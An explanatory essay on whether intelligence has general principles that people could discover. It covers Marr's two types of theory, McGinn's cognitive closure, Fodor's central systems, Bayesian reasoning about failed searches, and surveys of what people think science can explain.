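# Is the mind knowable in principle? The claim that intelligence has principles we have not yet found

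## What the claim says and what would count as evidence

Researchers in computer science, psychology and philosophy disagree about whether intelligence has general principles that people could discover, as chemists discovered the principles of burning. Such principles would explain how people, animals and now some machines learn, plan and solve problems. Some researchers believe that these principles exist and that science has yet to find most of them. Others regard a mind as a collection of special tricks with no general principles behind them. A few hold that the principles exist but that humans cannot understand them.

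No finished theory of intelligence exists, and engineers build the most capable artificial minds without one. These systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a huge collection of numbers called weights. Nobody sets the weights by hand. A training procedure starts with random weights, then repeatedly runs the network on examples and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. The finished network often works very well, but the people who trained it usually cannot explain how it works. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, an essay in the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reports that the success of "growing" AIs in this way has made some people wonder whether understanding intelligence was ever a real prospect. Yudkowsky and Soares think that it was, and still is.

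### Three claims in one

Intelligence is knowable in principle if some possible course of inquiry would lead to an understanding of it, whether or not anyone understands it now. People who use the phrase usually make three claims: that intelligence has a definite structure, that a compact theory can describe this structure, and that humans could find the theory.

A mind has a definite structure if there are facts about how it gets from what it perceives to what it does. The usual way to make this precise is to say that the process is computable, meaning that a machine could carry it out by following a step-by-step procedure, like the one for long division. This is a weak condition, because a process can meet it without anyone understanding why it works. Suppose somebody recorded every connection in a person's brain, along with the rule for how each cell responds to its neighbours, and ran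 the whole record on a computer. If the simulation behaved like the person, the brain would have a definite structure, but nobody would have learned why the person is clever. A neural network clearly meets the condition, since all its weights are stored in a file that anyone with access can open.

A compact theory is a much stronger requirement. It is a set of principles short enough for people to state and use, which predicts much more than its authors put into it. Computer scientists can define part of this idea exactly, using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a piece of data. A million alternating zeros and ones have a very low Kolmogorov complexity because a one-line program prints them. For a million coin tosses, the shortest program is almost certainly about as long as the list of tosses. A million digits of π look just as patternless, yet a short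 program prints them too, so looking patternless does not prove that data has no short description. Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár (2010), in *How Intelligible is Intelligence?*, give the Manhattan phone book as an example of real mess, since no simple edit to the first half would produce the numbers in the second. If intelligence resembles the phone book, it has a definite structure but no compact theory.

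(Kolmogorov complexity is only a rough stand-in for compactness. A useful theory of minds can leave out most of the detail of any one mind, and a very short program can baffle everybody who reads it.)

The claim about human discovery also needs separate treatment, because a theory could be short when written as a program and still depend on concepts that no human mind can form or measurements that nobody can make.

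### Embers, gears and consciousness

Yudkowsky and Soares use burning logs to separate principles from details. No two logs burn alike. The fire spreads differently each time, the embers fly off in different directions, and a microscope would only add to the confusion. An ancient philosopher might have concluded that nobody would ever fully understand fire. People nevertheless know what fire is and why it happens, and they can make it at will, though perhaps no one will ever predict which fragment of a given log floats off first.

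They say the same of a trained network. They grant that ChatGPT may have no short and complete description, because the mechanism behind a single behaviour could occur in a thousand places among its weights, but they deny that one messy mind shows that intelligence has to be messy.

This move could let a defender of compact theories classify every failed prediction as "embers" and never lose an argument. Another of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples, a car's differential, suggests a safeguard. A differential is the set of gears that lets two driven wheels turn at different speeds. A mechanic's model of it predicts very precisely how the gears turn while they interlock, but does not cover what happens once the teeth wear down. Anyone can see beforehand where the model stops applying. A theory of intelligence would need a similar boundary, and its proponents would have to set it before they saw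 the results.

Explaining intelligence is also different from explaining consciousness. In *Are you saying machines will become conscious?*, another page of the same supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as the ability to predict and steer the world, whether or not the reasoner's brain works like a human one. In *Effectiveness, Consciousness, and AI Welfare*, they use "consciousness" to mean subjective experience, the fact that there is something it is like to be a conscious creature. They think artificial intelligence probably does not require it. Someone could know exactly how a chess player picks her moves without knowing why thinking feels like anything to her. So an argument that consciousness will always be a mystery counts against a theory of intelligence only if we also assume that solving problems requires consciousness.

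### The claim from 1955 to 2025

The founding document of artificial intelligence, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955), already contains a version of the claim. It is based on the conjecture that everything about intelligence could in principle be "so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it". This is the computable form of the claim of definite structure. The conjecture sets no limit on the length of the description, so it could be true even if the description ran to a billion pages.

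Elsewhere in the proposal they expected something shorter. They wrote that the computers of the day might be too slow and too small for many of the brain's higher functions, but that the major obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have". They would hardly have written that if they had expected the missing programs to be enormous. They also described the task without appealing to consciousness. In the passage of the proposal that Nilsson (2012) quotes in *John McCarthy*, it is to make a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human being.

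John McCarthy, who took the lead in writing the proposal and gave the field its name, later turned the claim about a theory into a joke. In Salamon and colleagues' version, the recipe for a machine as capable as a person might be "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and .3 Manhattan Projects", and the Manhattan Project, which stands for the engineering, has to come after the theoretical breakthroughs. The wording varies, and Salamon and colleagues cite no source for theirs. Guillén Torres, in *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence*, dates a similar version to 1978. The New York Times' *John McCarthy, Pioneer in Artificial Intelligence, Dies at 84* (2011) gives 1.8 Einsteins and a tenth of the Manhattan Project's resources.

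Better evidence comes from a conversation with McCarthy that the journalist George Johnson recorded in *Machinery of the Mind* (1984). McCarthy told him that AI might "fall to brilliance so that all we lack is one Einstein". He then compared it to genetics, one of the difficult sciences, and said it could take just as long. (Johnson puts the time from Mendel's peas to the double helix at about a century.) McCarthy's view had changed little twenty years later. He wrote in a set of slides that understanding intelligence is a difficult scientific problem, but that scientists have solved lots of difficult problems (McCarthy, 2004). He also had a low opinion of present knowledge. Nilsson quotes him as writing that we understand human mental processes "only slightly better than a fish understands swimming".

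Salamon and colleagues turned the disagreement into a quantity that people could estimate, the intelligibility of intelligence. They defined it as the degree to which simple general principles, like those of physics, yield efficient algorithms for general intelligence. At the low end, such algorithms can only be a patchwork of solutions to special cases. McCarthy's remark implies a high degree. For the opposite view, they cite the psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who compared human intelligence to a Swiss army knife, a set of separate tools that evolution added one by one. The word "efficient" matters because simple and fully general learning methods, such as Solomonoff induction, already exist in theory but would need unlimited computing power to run. Salamon and colleagues concluded that the evidence weakly favoured a fairly high degree of intelligibility, but called that evidence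 extremely preliminary.

Some researchers have proposed candidate principles. *On the Principles of Parsimony and Self-Consistency for the Emergence of Intelligence* (2022) presents parsimony and self-consistency as the basis of a single computational framework for perception and decision making. It also sets a standard for any rival principles, which must rest on objectives that people can measure from finite observations and must lead to systems that run on limited resources. Such a framework has the form of a compact theory, but whether it is one depends on how much it predicts that its authors did not already know.

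The supplement of 2025 asks the question outright in a page called *Is intelligence understandable in principle?*, and the answer there is "Probably." Yudkowsky and Soares give four reasons in the longer essay. (Yudkowsky and Soares belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which also published the 2010 paper, so the agreement between the two texts is not that of strangers.)

One reason to think the mind is knowable in principle is that scientists have often come to understand phenomena that people had declared unknowable, as the vitalists did with life.

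Another piece of evidence is that intelligence shows regularities. Fire burned in similar ways in many places, which hinted at something general behind it, whereas last week's winning lottery numbers show no such pattern. Intelligence appears in every human being. The inventors of the nuclear reactor had more or less the same brain-building genes as people who chipped handaxes, and did not first need to evolve a brain area specialised for reactors. Bees, whose brains evolved specifically for building hives, cannot also build dams.

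Yudkowsky and Soares note that scientists can describe single neurons well, and anybody can explain that Bob went shopping alone because he was angry with Alice, but little is understood between those two levels. They argue that there must be something to find there, because your mother predicts your behaviour better than the best formal models of brains do. They also cite amnesiacs who repeat the same joke word for word, and argue that some stable calculation must be producing it.

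Their main reason is that people have already made progress. Computer science and probability theory define exactly what "simple" means and how well a hypothesis fits the evidence, so whether "my neighbor is a witch" is a simpler explanation of lightning than Maxwell's equations is not a matter of taste. People also fully understand at least some machines that surpass humans in a narrow field, such as the chess computer Deep Blue, because programmers wrote their code by hand.

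### Marr's two types of theory

The vision scientist David Marr (1977), in *Artificial Intelligence*, described what it would look like to find a principle of intelligence, or to learn that there is none, and his account is still useful. He split the solution of any information-processing problem into a theory of the computation, which covers what the system computes and why, and an algorithm, which is how the system computes it and usually depends on the hardware.

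His example is the Fourier transform, which takes a signal such as a sound and works out how much of each frequency it contains. For $N$ samples $x_0, \dots, x_{N-1}$ the standard definition is

$$X_k = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x_n\, e^{-2\pi i kn/N},$$

where $X_k$ measures the strength and timing of frequency number $k$. That line is the theory. Several algorithms carry it out. Adding up the terms one by one takes about $N^2$ steps, roughly a million for 1,024 samples; the Fast Fourier Transform reaches the same numbers in something like ten thousand; and an arrangement of lenses can do the job in parallel with light. Somebody who studied the lenses without the formula could learn a great deal about glass and miss what the device is for. When a problem divides this way, Marr says that it has a Type 1 theory. Once someone has found the theory, he adds, nobody ever has to find it again.

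A statement does not count as a principle of intelligence just because it is short. "Take the opponent's king" gives the goal of chess in four words but does not explain how to play. Exhaustive search through all possible games is also short to describe and would solve chess in principle, but it would not explain what good players do.

A problem has a Type 2 theory when many processes solve it by acting at once and their interaction "is its own simplest description". Marr's candidate was protein folding. He suspected that parts of vision were also Type 2, such as separating a figure from its background, which may draw on many scraps of knowledge about how objects hold together. He thought English grammar might be another case. The two types are the ends of a spectrum, as he says in a footnote, and a single ability can mix them. Some parts of intelligence could therefore have clean principles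 while others are an irreducible tangle, in which case the question of whether intelligence has a theory would have no simple yes-or-no answer.

Marr then writes of Type 1 theories, "If one is found, well and good", but failing to find one does not mean that none exists. A large, clumsy program that solves a problem may hide a simple theory whose key decisions are buried under hundreds of administrative ones, so we can't tell from the program's clumsiness whether such a theory exists.

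A clean theory settles the matter only if it is correct, and an approximation can pass for a correct theory for years. In Marr's own field, Béla Julesz proposed that people can tell textures apart only when the textures differ in how often each brightness occurs, or in how the brightnesses of pairs of points are related. The theory was concise and fitted much of the data. Then Julesz himself found patterns that differ in the second respect but that people still cannot distinguish. Marr gave up this theory for a messier one built on many grouping processes.

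### When an observation counts

An observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio, which is the first probability divided by the second, measures how strong the support is. An observation with a ratio of 1 supports neither side. The philosopher who despaired of explaining fire because no two logs burn alike was relying on an observation with a ratio close to 1. Logs would burn unevenly whether or not a theory could explain fire, since a simple chemical process acting on irregular wood produces irregular flames. The bare fact that brains are complicated is weak evidence against principles of intelligence for much the same reason.

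Failed searches are a more interesting case. Marr is right that they prove nothing, but they can still shift the odds, and how far depends on how good the search was. The numbers in the following example are inventions, there only to show the arithmetic. Suppose someone is 70% confident that a compact theory of intelligence exists, and thinks that if it does, researchers had a 20% chance of finding it by now. They have not found it. Failure had an 80% probability if the theory exists and was certain if it does not, so the new confidence is

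$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.8}{0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 1} = \frac{0.56}{0.86} \approx 65\%.$$

Seventy years of failure have lowered the probability by five points. Now suppose that, if the theory exists, the chance of success by now was 70%. The chance of failure was then only 30%, and the same calculation gives $0.21/0.51$, or about 41%. With a 95% chance of success, the result is roughly 10%. Two people can therefore agree on the whole history of AI, start from the same 70% prior, and reach very different probabilities because they disagree about how hard the problem is.

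McCarthy's comparison with genetics implies that research so far had a low chance of finding a theory of intelligence. If the problem needs about a century, and serious work began with the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, the lack of a theory is not very surprising. Marr thought the early years had mostly taught researchers that the first twenty obvious ideas were too simple or wrong, which also suggests that the search had barely started. But a great many able people have looked since then, and they might have found a theory by now if it were simple enough to fit on a page. Nobody has a good way to estimate the chance that past research would have succeeded, but anyone who argues from its failure should still give a guess.

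The success of neural networks is another kind of evidence. Salamon and colleagues wrote in 2010 that the less intelligible intelligence is, the more one should expect AI to advance gradually and through black boxes, systems that work without anyone understanding why. Much of the progress since then has come through black boxes, as Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say. By the 2010 paper's test, this counts against a compact theory of intelligence, though probably not heavily. Growing a system may be easier than understanding one, just as people bred dogs and wheat for thousands of years before anyone knew of genes. In that case, black boxes would have come first even if a compact theory exists.

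Failed searches cannot help us decide between a mind that has no compact theory and a mind whose theory humans cannot grasp. The same invented numbers show why. The original 70% chance that a theory exists could be made up of a 56% chance that it is within human reach and a 14% chance that it is beyond it. If researchers had a 25% chance of finding a reachable theory by now, their chance of finding a theory, if one exists, is still 20%. After they fail, the chance of a reachable theory drops from 56% to 49%, the chance of an unreachable one rises from 14% to 16%, and the chance of no theory rises from 30% to 35%. The last two grow in proportion because failure was certain in both cases, and their ratio will stay the same however long the search continues without success. Deciding between them takes an argument about the limits of human understanding.

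## Philosophical arguments that human beings cannot understand the mind

The philosopher Colin McGinn made the best-known argument that human beings cannot understand the mind. In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), he asked how a brain made of cells that feel nothing gives rise to conscious experience. He thinks the question has an ordinary scientific answer, but that humans will never find it because their minds cannot form the concepts it requires.

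### McGinn on consciousness

McGinn calls this condition cognitive closure. A type of mind is cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that property or theory. An armadillo cannot do elementary arithmetic, and a monkey presumably cannot think about electrons, even though electrons exist. A mind closed to an explanation may still notice that something needs explaining. McGinn imagines a creature that can form ideas only by copying what it has perceived, as David Hume believed people do. It could observe that a gas presses harder on its container as the gas warms up, and could wonder why, but this ordinary fact would always baffle it because it could never think of molecules, which it has never perceived. McGinn thinks consciousness baffles people in the same way.

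McGinn starts from the claim that some natural property of the brain, which he calls P, explains consciousness, and that some true theory describes how. He cannot say what P is. He infers that it exists because it seems worse to him to suppose that the match between brain states and experiences has no explanation or is a miracle. He compares the problem to the origin of life, where we expect some natural account of how living things came from lifeless matter, whether or not anyone can work it out.

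He then considers how people might discover P. Introspection, the mind's awareness of its own states, reveals experiences but not their connection to the brain. Someone with a headache feels the pain but learns nothing about how cells produce it. Thinking harder about the concept of pain would not help either, just as nobody could have worked out biology by thinking about the word "life".

An observer who looks at a person's brain sees shapes, colours and moving parts, but never the person's experience. Human senses present things laid out in space, and McGinn holds that no spatial property could explain how the brain is connected to experience. He asks readers to imagine seeing something in a brain that would make the connection clear, and predicts that they will fail.

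That leaves inference. McGinn grants that scientists constantly infer things nobody can see, but he thinks they form the new concepts by extending what they observe, as they arrived at molecules by picturing ordinary objects on a much smaller scale. He adds that an explanation of physical data needs only concepts that bear on physical data. An observer does not see consciousness in a brain, so explaining what the observer does see requires neither consciousness nor the property behind it. If introspection, perception and inference all fail, humans cannot grasp P.

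McGinn therefore accepts that the mind has a definite structure and denies only that people can grasp one part of it. Views like his are usually called mysterianism. The first tenet he lists in the later *Mysterianism Revisited* is "Unknowability does not imply non-existence." He even suspects that the theory of consciousness is fairly simple. Consciousness appeared early in evolution and exists across the animal kingdom, so he guesses that it took less biological engineering than language. Of the three claims people make when they call something knowable, he would accept that consciousness has a definite structure, probably accept that it has a compact theory, and reject only that humans can discover it.

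McGinn is much more hopeful about understanding intelligence than consciousness. He writes that people are good at explaining actions by beliefs and desires, and seem "not entirely out of our depth" with theories of language. His 1989 argument does not apply to a theory of how people reason and plan, unless reasoning and planning depend on consciousness. His book *Problems in Philosophy* (1993) goes further. *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (Vlerick and Boudry, 2017) reports that the book adds the self, free will, meaning and knowledge to the problems he considers closed to human understanding, and the last two are clearly connected with intelligence. His reason is a conjecture that people understand things only by breaking them down into basic elements and finding laws for how the elements combine. But that style of explanation suits at least some intelligent behaviour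 very well, since programmers use it to explain how a chess computer plays.

The step about inference looks like the weakest part of the 1989 argument. Physicists use concepts, such as the quantum wave function, that are not small versions of anything people see. Arias Domínguez (2019), in *La clausura cognitiva permanece abierta*, argues that the whole thesis rests on a naive empiricism, and McGinn's claim about how scientists form concepts seems a clear example of it. McGinn also examines the two sources of evidence separately, but researchers who study consciousness record people's reports of their experience together with their brain activity at that moment. A theory of how the two correspond would have to explain both. McGinn would answer that concepts from one side can never bridge the gap to the other, but this assumes nearly what he set out to prove.

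He also admits that mathematical concepts do not seem to come from perception or introspection, which could weaken his argument. He uses the point to imagine a very different mind, perhaps God's, that thinks about brains the way people think about numbers. But people already think about numbers, and he gives no reason why they could not use the same ability for at least some of their thinking about brains.

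McGinn has a separate argument that humans cannot understand a theory of how a bat's brain produces its experience of finding its way by echoes. *On Understanding a Theory on Conscious Experiences*, an article by the philosopher Erhan Demircioglu, sets out the premises. Understanding a theory requires grasping all its concepts, and this theory must include the concept of the bat's experience. People could grasp that concept only if they could have such experiences themselves, and they can't. Robert Kirk objected that it is unreasonable to expect a theory to give its readers a new kind of experience, because no theory could. Demircioglu replies that McGinn doesn't expect this. On McGinn's view, the theory might succeed in explaining the bat's experience even though humans cannot understand it.

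Even if this argument works, it leaves the bat's intelligence alone. If an echo returns after $t$ seconds and sound travels at $c$ metres per second, the moth that reflected it is at a distance of

$$d = \frac{ct}{2},$$

so at about 340 metres per second an echo that takes 10 milliseconds comes from 1.7 metres away. A theory of how bats catch moths needs concepts like delay, distance and speed, all of which people have.

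### Questions with answers that nobody could understand

Daniel Dennett and Uriah Kriegel both attack McGinn's comparison with animals. People can ask how the brain produces consciousness, whereas a monkey can neither understand electrons nor ask about them. *On an Argument from Analogy for the Possibility of Human Cognitive Closure* (Demircioglu, 2016) quotes both philosophers. Dennett imagines a Library of Babel that contains every possible book. One book must be the best statement of the solution that anyone could give in under five hundred pages of short, grammatical English sentences. People can in principle understand all such sentences, so he asks why they could not understand that book. Kriegel considers it a conceptual truth that anyone who can formulate a problem can also formulate its solution, because understanding a question includes understanding its possible answers.

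Neither reply seems strong enough to rule out closure. A child of ten may follow each short sentence in a book on relativity and still not understand relativity. If English has no words for the concept that matters, even the best statement in English may be a poor one. Dennett's library also contains every wrong solution in equally good English, so a reader who could understand the right volume would still need some way to recognise it. Kriegel's principle is hard to reconcile with McGinn's imaginary creature, which seems able to ask why a warm gas presses harder although it could never think of the answer.

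Demircioglu defends only the possibility that human beings are cognitively closed to some subjects. He distinguishes closure that depends on language from closure that does not, and argues that animals have some closure of the second kind, for which their inability to understand questions is irrelevant. An analogy from those cases to human beings withstands Dennett and Kriegel's objection, but it doesn't show which subjects, if any, human beings are closed to.

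Vlerick and Boudry have a better objection, which is that McGinn confuses the ability to produce a true theory with the ability to make intuitive sense of it. A person can have one without the other. Anyone can thoroughly understand Ptolemy's astronomy, in which the sun goes round the earth, though it is false. Physicists calculate very accurately with quantum mechanics, in which a particle can be in two places at once, yet perhaps none of them can picture how. Vlerick and Boudry call a permanent inability to make intuitive sense of something "psychological closure". They argue that McGinn has shown at most this kind of closure, since his evidence is that people are bewildered when they think about the mind and the brain.

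Vlerick and Boudry's charge fits some of McGinn's steps better than others. It fits better when he asks readers to imagine a visible property of the brain that would remove their puzzlement, because there he relies on what people find intelligible. It fits less well with his claim about inference, which concerns the concepts scientists can form at all, so Vlerick and Boudry need a separate answer to that claim. In a footnote, they limit their conclusion to the failure of McGinn's argument. They don't claim to have shown that the human mind is open to everything.

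Pakize Arıkan Sandıkçı defends McGinn by arguing that an accurate representation of a truth does not give anyone real access to it unless they also grasp it inwardly. This may be right about the word "understanding", but it changes little for a theory of intelligence. A compact theory does not have to feel intuitive to anyone, and one as strange as quantum mechanics would still qualify.

### Chomsky's mysteries and Fodor's central systems

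McGinn took the general idea of closure from Jerry Fodor and the linguist Noam Chomsky, whose arguments apply to much more than consciousness. Chomsky distinguishes problems, which human minds are equipped to solve even if nobody has yet done so, from mysteries, which they are not. He got the idea from language, where he holds that children learn their first language quickly because they have a mental faculty that fits languages of a particular type, and that the same faculty makes other possible languages unlearnable. He suggests that human science also depends on a faculty with a definite structure, which makes some theories easy for people to find and others impossible.

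McGinn mentions another possible mystery besides consciousness. In a footnote, he says Chomsky thought the causation of behaviour might be one. If it is, people could describe the grammar a speaker knows but never explain why she said one thing rather than another. This would limit theories of intelligence, though they could still explain a good deal.

Chomsky calls it a truism that human cognition has limits. Fodor, a philosopher of psychology, thought the same about any finite mind, whether or not it had evolved. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, quote his remark that there must be "thoughts that we are unequipped to think". They also cite the psychologist Steven Pinker's evolutionary argument that natural selection is economical and would not have favored brains that could understand everything. Optimists reply that brains evolved by making sense of the world,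 so the world should be intelligible to them.

Even if all this is true, it doesn't settle whether intelligence has principles that people can find. Human understanding can have limits without those principles lying beyond them. Chomsky's own example gives some grounds for hope, because it suggests that people can work out things that one mental faculty doesn't learn easily. A linguist can invent a language that forms questions by reversing the words of a sentence. Children may never pick it up the way they pick up English, but adults can write down its rule and apply it on paper.

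Fodor also made an argument specifically about intelligence in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). He divided the mind into input systems, such as vision, and central systems, which we use to decide what to believe and do. An input system uses only limited information. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of the same length look unequal because their arrowheads point in different directions, and they still look unequal to someone who has just measured them. The visual system does not use this knowledge, so psychologists can study vision without first having a theory of everything a person knows.

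Central systems have no such restriction. Fodor took scientific reasoning as his model, and in science a fact about any subject may bear on any other. How well the evidence supports a hypothesis can also depend on the whole body of beliefs, for example on whether accepting it would keep that body simpler than accepting a rival would. A person with $n$ beliefs has $2^n$ sets of beliefs that might be relevant to a decision. For only 300 beliefs, this is about $2 \times 10^{90}$ sets, more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. Nobody checks them all, yet people often think of the relevant fact within seconds. Fodor did not see how any theory of the day could explain this. He proposed, half in jest, a law that the more global a mental process is, the less anybody understands it, and he expected little from a science of central systems.

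If Fodor is right, psychologists may produce good theories of vision but explain almost nothing about the part of the mind most people would call intelligent. One reply is that science, his model for this part of the mind, is unrepresentative of how individuals think. Science takes decades and thousands of people, while someone deciding what to have for lunch ignores nearly everything she knows and often forgets something important. Her reasoning may use shortcuts that are much easier to study. Fodor's argument also relies on the failures of earlier research, which are weak evidence if that research had little chance of succeeding anyway.

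Large language models have since weakened one version of Fodor's doubt. These neural networks, trained on enormous amounts of text, can often use a fact about one subject to help answer a question about another, so a computable process can do at least some of what Fodor attributed to central systems. But engineers produced these models by training, without a theory of how to find what is relevant, so the models' success does not refute his claim that nobody understands such processes.

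### Instruments, mathematics and other people

Arguments from closure are usually about what one unaided mind can understand. Boudry and his colleagues point out that scientists rely on tools and on each other. People cannot see ultraviolet light or hear ultrasound, but they build detectors that turn both into something they can see or hear. Writing extends memory, and climate scientists use mathematical models and computers to follow processes that nobody could follow in their head. The physicists involved in discovering the Higgs boson understand between them everything that went into the discovery, though probably no single physicist does.

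Mathematics lets people work out facts about things they cannot imagine. Boudry and colleagues' example is the tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube. A cube in $n$ dimensions has $2^n$ corners, because each corner is a choice between two values for each of $n$ coordinates. At each corner $n$ edges meet, and every edge has two ends, so there are

$$\frac{n \cdot 2^n}{2} = n\,2^{n-1}$$

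edges. For $n = 3$ this gives the 8 corners and 12 edges of an ordinary cube, which anyone can check by counting. For $n = 4$ it gives 16 corners and 32 edges, although most people could not picture the object if their lives depended on it.

Boudry and colleagues imagine alien anthropologists who visited the earth 40,000 years ago. The aliens might have reported that human brains had evolved to deal with medium-sized objects at low speeds, and that people would therefore never understand curved space-time. They would have been wrong, although human biology has changed little since. The example is a good warning against inferring the limits of science from how the brain evolved, but it was picked because people succeeded. If there are theories that people will always be too limited to discover, nobody could list one as a failure, so successes alone cannot show how many such theories exist.

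Boudry and colleagues conclude that anyone who declares a problem closed to human understanding has to show that no possible combination of such aids, including future ones, would bring people nearer to a solution. McGinn could hardly meet that standard, and neither could anyone else. But an optimist can't show that some combination of aids would work, either. Boudry and colleagues are more convincing when they say that research might reach its limit gradually, getting slower and more expensive without ever reaching a point where the next step is impossible. The principles of intelligence could then be knowable in principle but cost more to discover than anyone will ever pay.

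The physicist David Wolpert doubts that mathematics is as open-ended as this suggests. In *What Can We Know About That Which We Cannot Even Imagine?* (2022) he stresses how limited human language is, and asks whether human mathematics has the same limits, since people ultimately have to put it into language. If it does, people cannot escape their situation by doing more mathematics, and they may never notice what they are missing. This is a real gap in the case for optimism, but it is equally a gap for every science. Wolpert gives no special reason to think that the principles of intelligence, as opposed to those of chemistry, are among the things that nobody can imagine. (Arguments from Gödel's theorems are a different matter, because they start from proofs about formal systems and not from the makeup of human beings.)

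In a passage that Scientific American quotes, the astronomer Martin Rees suggests that attempts to understand very complex systems such as our own brains may be the first to reach the limits of human thought. Perhaps, he says, neither brains nor electronic machines can ever know everything about themselves. His worry is about complexity rather than consciousness, so it bears directly on intelligence. But a theory of intelligence does not require knowing everything about a brain.

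### Knowing that an explanation exists before anyone has it

McGinn claims to know that a theory exists which he cannot state. Thomas Nagel had already described how this could happen in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974). He imagines that someone who knows nothing of metamorphosis locks a caterpillar in a sterile safe and finds a butterfly there weeks later. If this person knows that the safe has been shut the whole time, he has reason to believe that the butterfly is, or once was, the caterpillar, but he has no idea in what sense this might be so. Nagel thought people might be in the same position about the mind, with good evidence that mental events are physical events but no understanding of how that could be true.

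In Nagel's example, someone locks a caterpillar in a safe and later finds a butterfly there. His evidence that the caterpillar became the butterfly is only as good as his grounds for excluding other explanations. The lock does not exclude one possibility Nagel mentions, that a tiny winged parasite inside the caterpillar ate it and grew into the butterfly. Someone who argues that the brain must contain an explanation of consciousness likewise has to exclude the possibility that something else is involved.

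For intelligence, this part of the inference is well supported. Damage to the brain can destroy the ability to speak or plan, and engineers can record every step by which training turns a neural network with random weights into a skilled player. Unlike Nagel's observer, who sees inside the safe only before and after, they can watch the change happen. The observer can be certain that some process turned the caterpillar into the butterfly, but he can't tell whether that process has a short explanation. It could follow a few general rules of development or consist of a million unrelated accidents, and he would find the same butterfly when he opened the safe. Nagel's example therefore supports the claim that intelligence has a definite structure, but not the claim that it has a compact theory.

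In *Ignorance and Imagination* (2006), Daniel Stoljar hypothesizes that people are ignorant of a type of truth that is relevant to the nature of experience but is not itself about experience. He illustrates this with slugs living on a mosaic made of triangles and pieces shaped like slices of pie. Their senses detect triangles and circles, but not the slices that form the circles. A philosophical slug might prove that no arrangement of triangles yields a circle, and conclude that circles are a basic feature of the world. The proof would be sound, but the slug would be wrong about circles because it had never come across the slices.

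Stoljar uses this against people who argue that consciousness cannot be physical because they can imagine all the physical facts without it. He replies that they have probably not imagined all of them. His argument, unlike McGinn's, works even if the ignorance is temporary, and in his example the slugs might one day find a way to detect the slices.

Researchers studying intelligence might similarly lack some type of fact that would turn their findings about brains and networks into a theory. This would explain why a long search has produced no theory even if one exists. But almost any failure would fit this hypothesis equally well, so the lack of a theory is not by itself evidence for it. Anyone who proposes it should also say what sort of fact is missing, or at least what would be easier to predict once people had it.

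### What people think science can explain

Many people feel that some parts of the mind are beyond science. In *Can Science Explain the Human Mind?*, the psychologists Gottlieb and Lombrozo (2018) investigated which parts, using six studies with about 1,400 participants. Five studies recruited participants from an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and the sixth used 299 undergraduates at the University of California, Berkeley. In the first study, 317 people rated 46 mental phenomena, including falling in love, reaching for objects and using language. They said on a scale from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that science could one day fully explain each one, and whether the idea made them uncomfortable. Each person then rated all 46 on one other quality, such as complexity or whether only the person having the experience could know what it was like.

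Gottlieb and Lombrozo compared the average ratings of the phenomena. The more private an experience was rated, the less people thought science could explain it, with a correlation of −0.67, where −1 is a perfect inverse relation and 0 is no relation. People also thought science was less able to explain phenomena they considered unique to humans (−0.51) or under conscious control (−0.39). Complexity made almost no difference (−0.06). When the researchers put all six qualities into one statistical model, privacy had by far the largest weight, and complexity had no detectable effect.

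Later studies separated ideas the first had lumped together. The most important feature of private experience was that others could guess at it but never truly know it. Whether people thought an ability helped make humans exceptional mattered more than whether only humans had it. The pattern held in a larger set of 92 phenomena and among the Berkeley students, who had taken four psychology courses on average. Students who had taken more courses were no more inclined to think science could explain the mind.

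These are correlations between average ratings, so they do not show how any one person thinks. If intelligence has no compact theory, the most likely reason is that it consists of many special cases, like the entries in a phone book. Yet people's sense of what lies beyond science is related to how private an experience is, and hardly to how complex it is. The privacy of an experience is little evidence of whether learning or planning has general principles. The feeling that nobody will ever explain the mind is therefore poor evidence about intelligence, since people would probably have it whether or not such principles exist.

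Another reason for caution is that the phenomena people thought science could not explain were almost exactly those they did not want it to explain (the two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.92). Gottlieb and Lombrozo cannot tell which attitude produces the other, or whether both have the same causes. In an NPR article excerpted in Mad in America's *Can Science Explain the Human Mind?* (2017), Lombrozo warned that the findings are about people's beliefs, not about what science can explain. They may be more useful for predicting where people would resist a correct theory. The participants were also not especially pessimistic, since the average rating in the two largest data sets was about 4.8, somewhat above the middle of the scale.

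David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed about 1,800 professional philosophers in the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, which included a question on whether there is a hard problem of consciousness, the problem of why physical processes should come with any experience at all. About 62% accepted or leaned towards the view that there is one, and about 30% took the opposite view. A philosopher can accept that the hard problem exists and still think it can be solved. Chalmers, who named it, has spent much of his career looking for laws that connect physical processes with experience.

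Expert opinion can be good evidence when the experts have often been right about similar questions and have found out when they were wrong. Philosophers have had little chance to test their judgments about consciousness, and past verdicts that something was unknowable do not have a good record. The question was also about experience rather than intelligence, so a philosopher could answer yes and still expect a complete theory of intelligence within ten years.

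## What theorems rule out and what they leave open

Some researchers have tried to prove whether the mind is knowable in principle, a question that intuitions and surveys have not settled. Most of the theorems they use are about computer programs or arithmetic, so applying them to minds takes a further argument. The conclusion also depends on exactly what a theorem rules out. For example, a proof that nobody can predict a person's every move would not rule out principles of intelligence, just as chemists can understand a fire well even though nobody can predict its embers.

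### A program that does what a brain does

In an essay on the Oxford Martin School website (2012), the physicist David Deutsch argues that a thinking machine must be possible because computation is universal. Given enough time and memory, a program on a general-purpose computer can imitate the behavior of any physical object to any desired accuracy. Brains are physical objects, so some program can do what a brain does. The philosopher John Searle had dismissed the idea that the mind is a program as another metaphor, like earlier comparisons with steam engines and telegraphs. Deutsch replies that universality follows from the known laws of physics and so isn't a metaphor.

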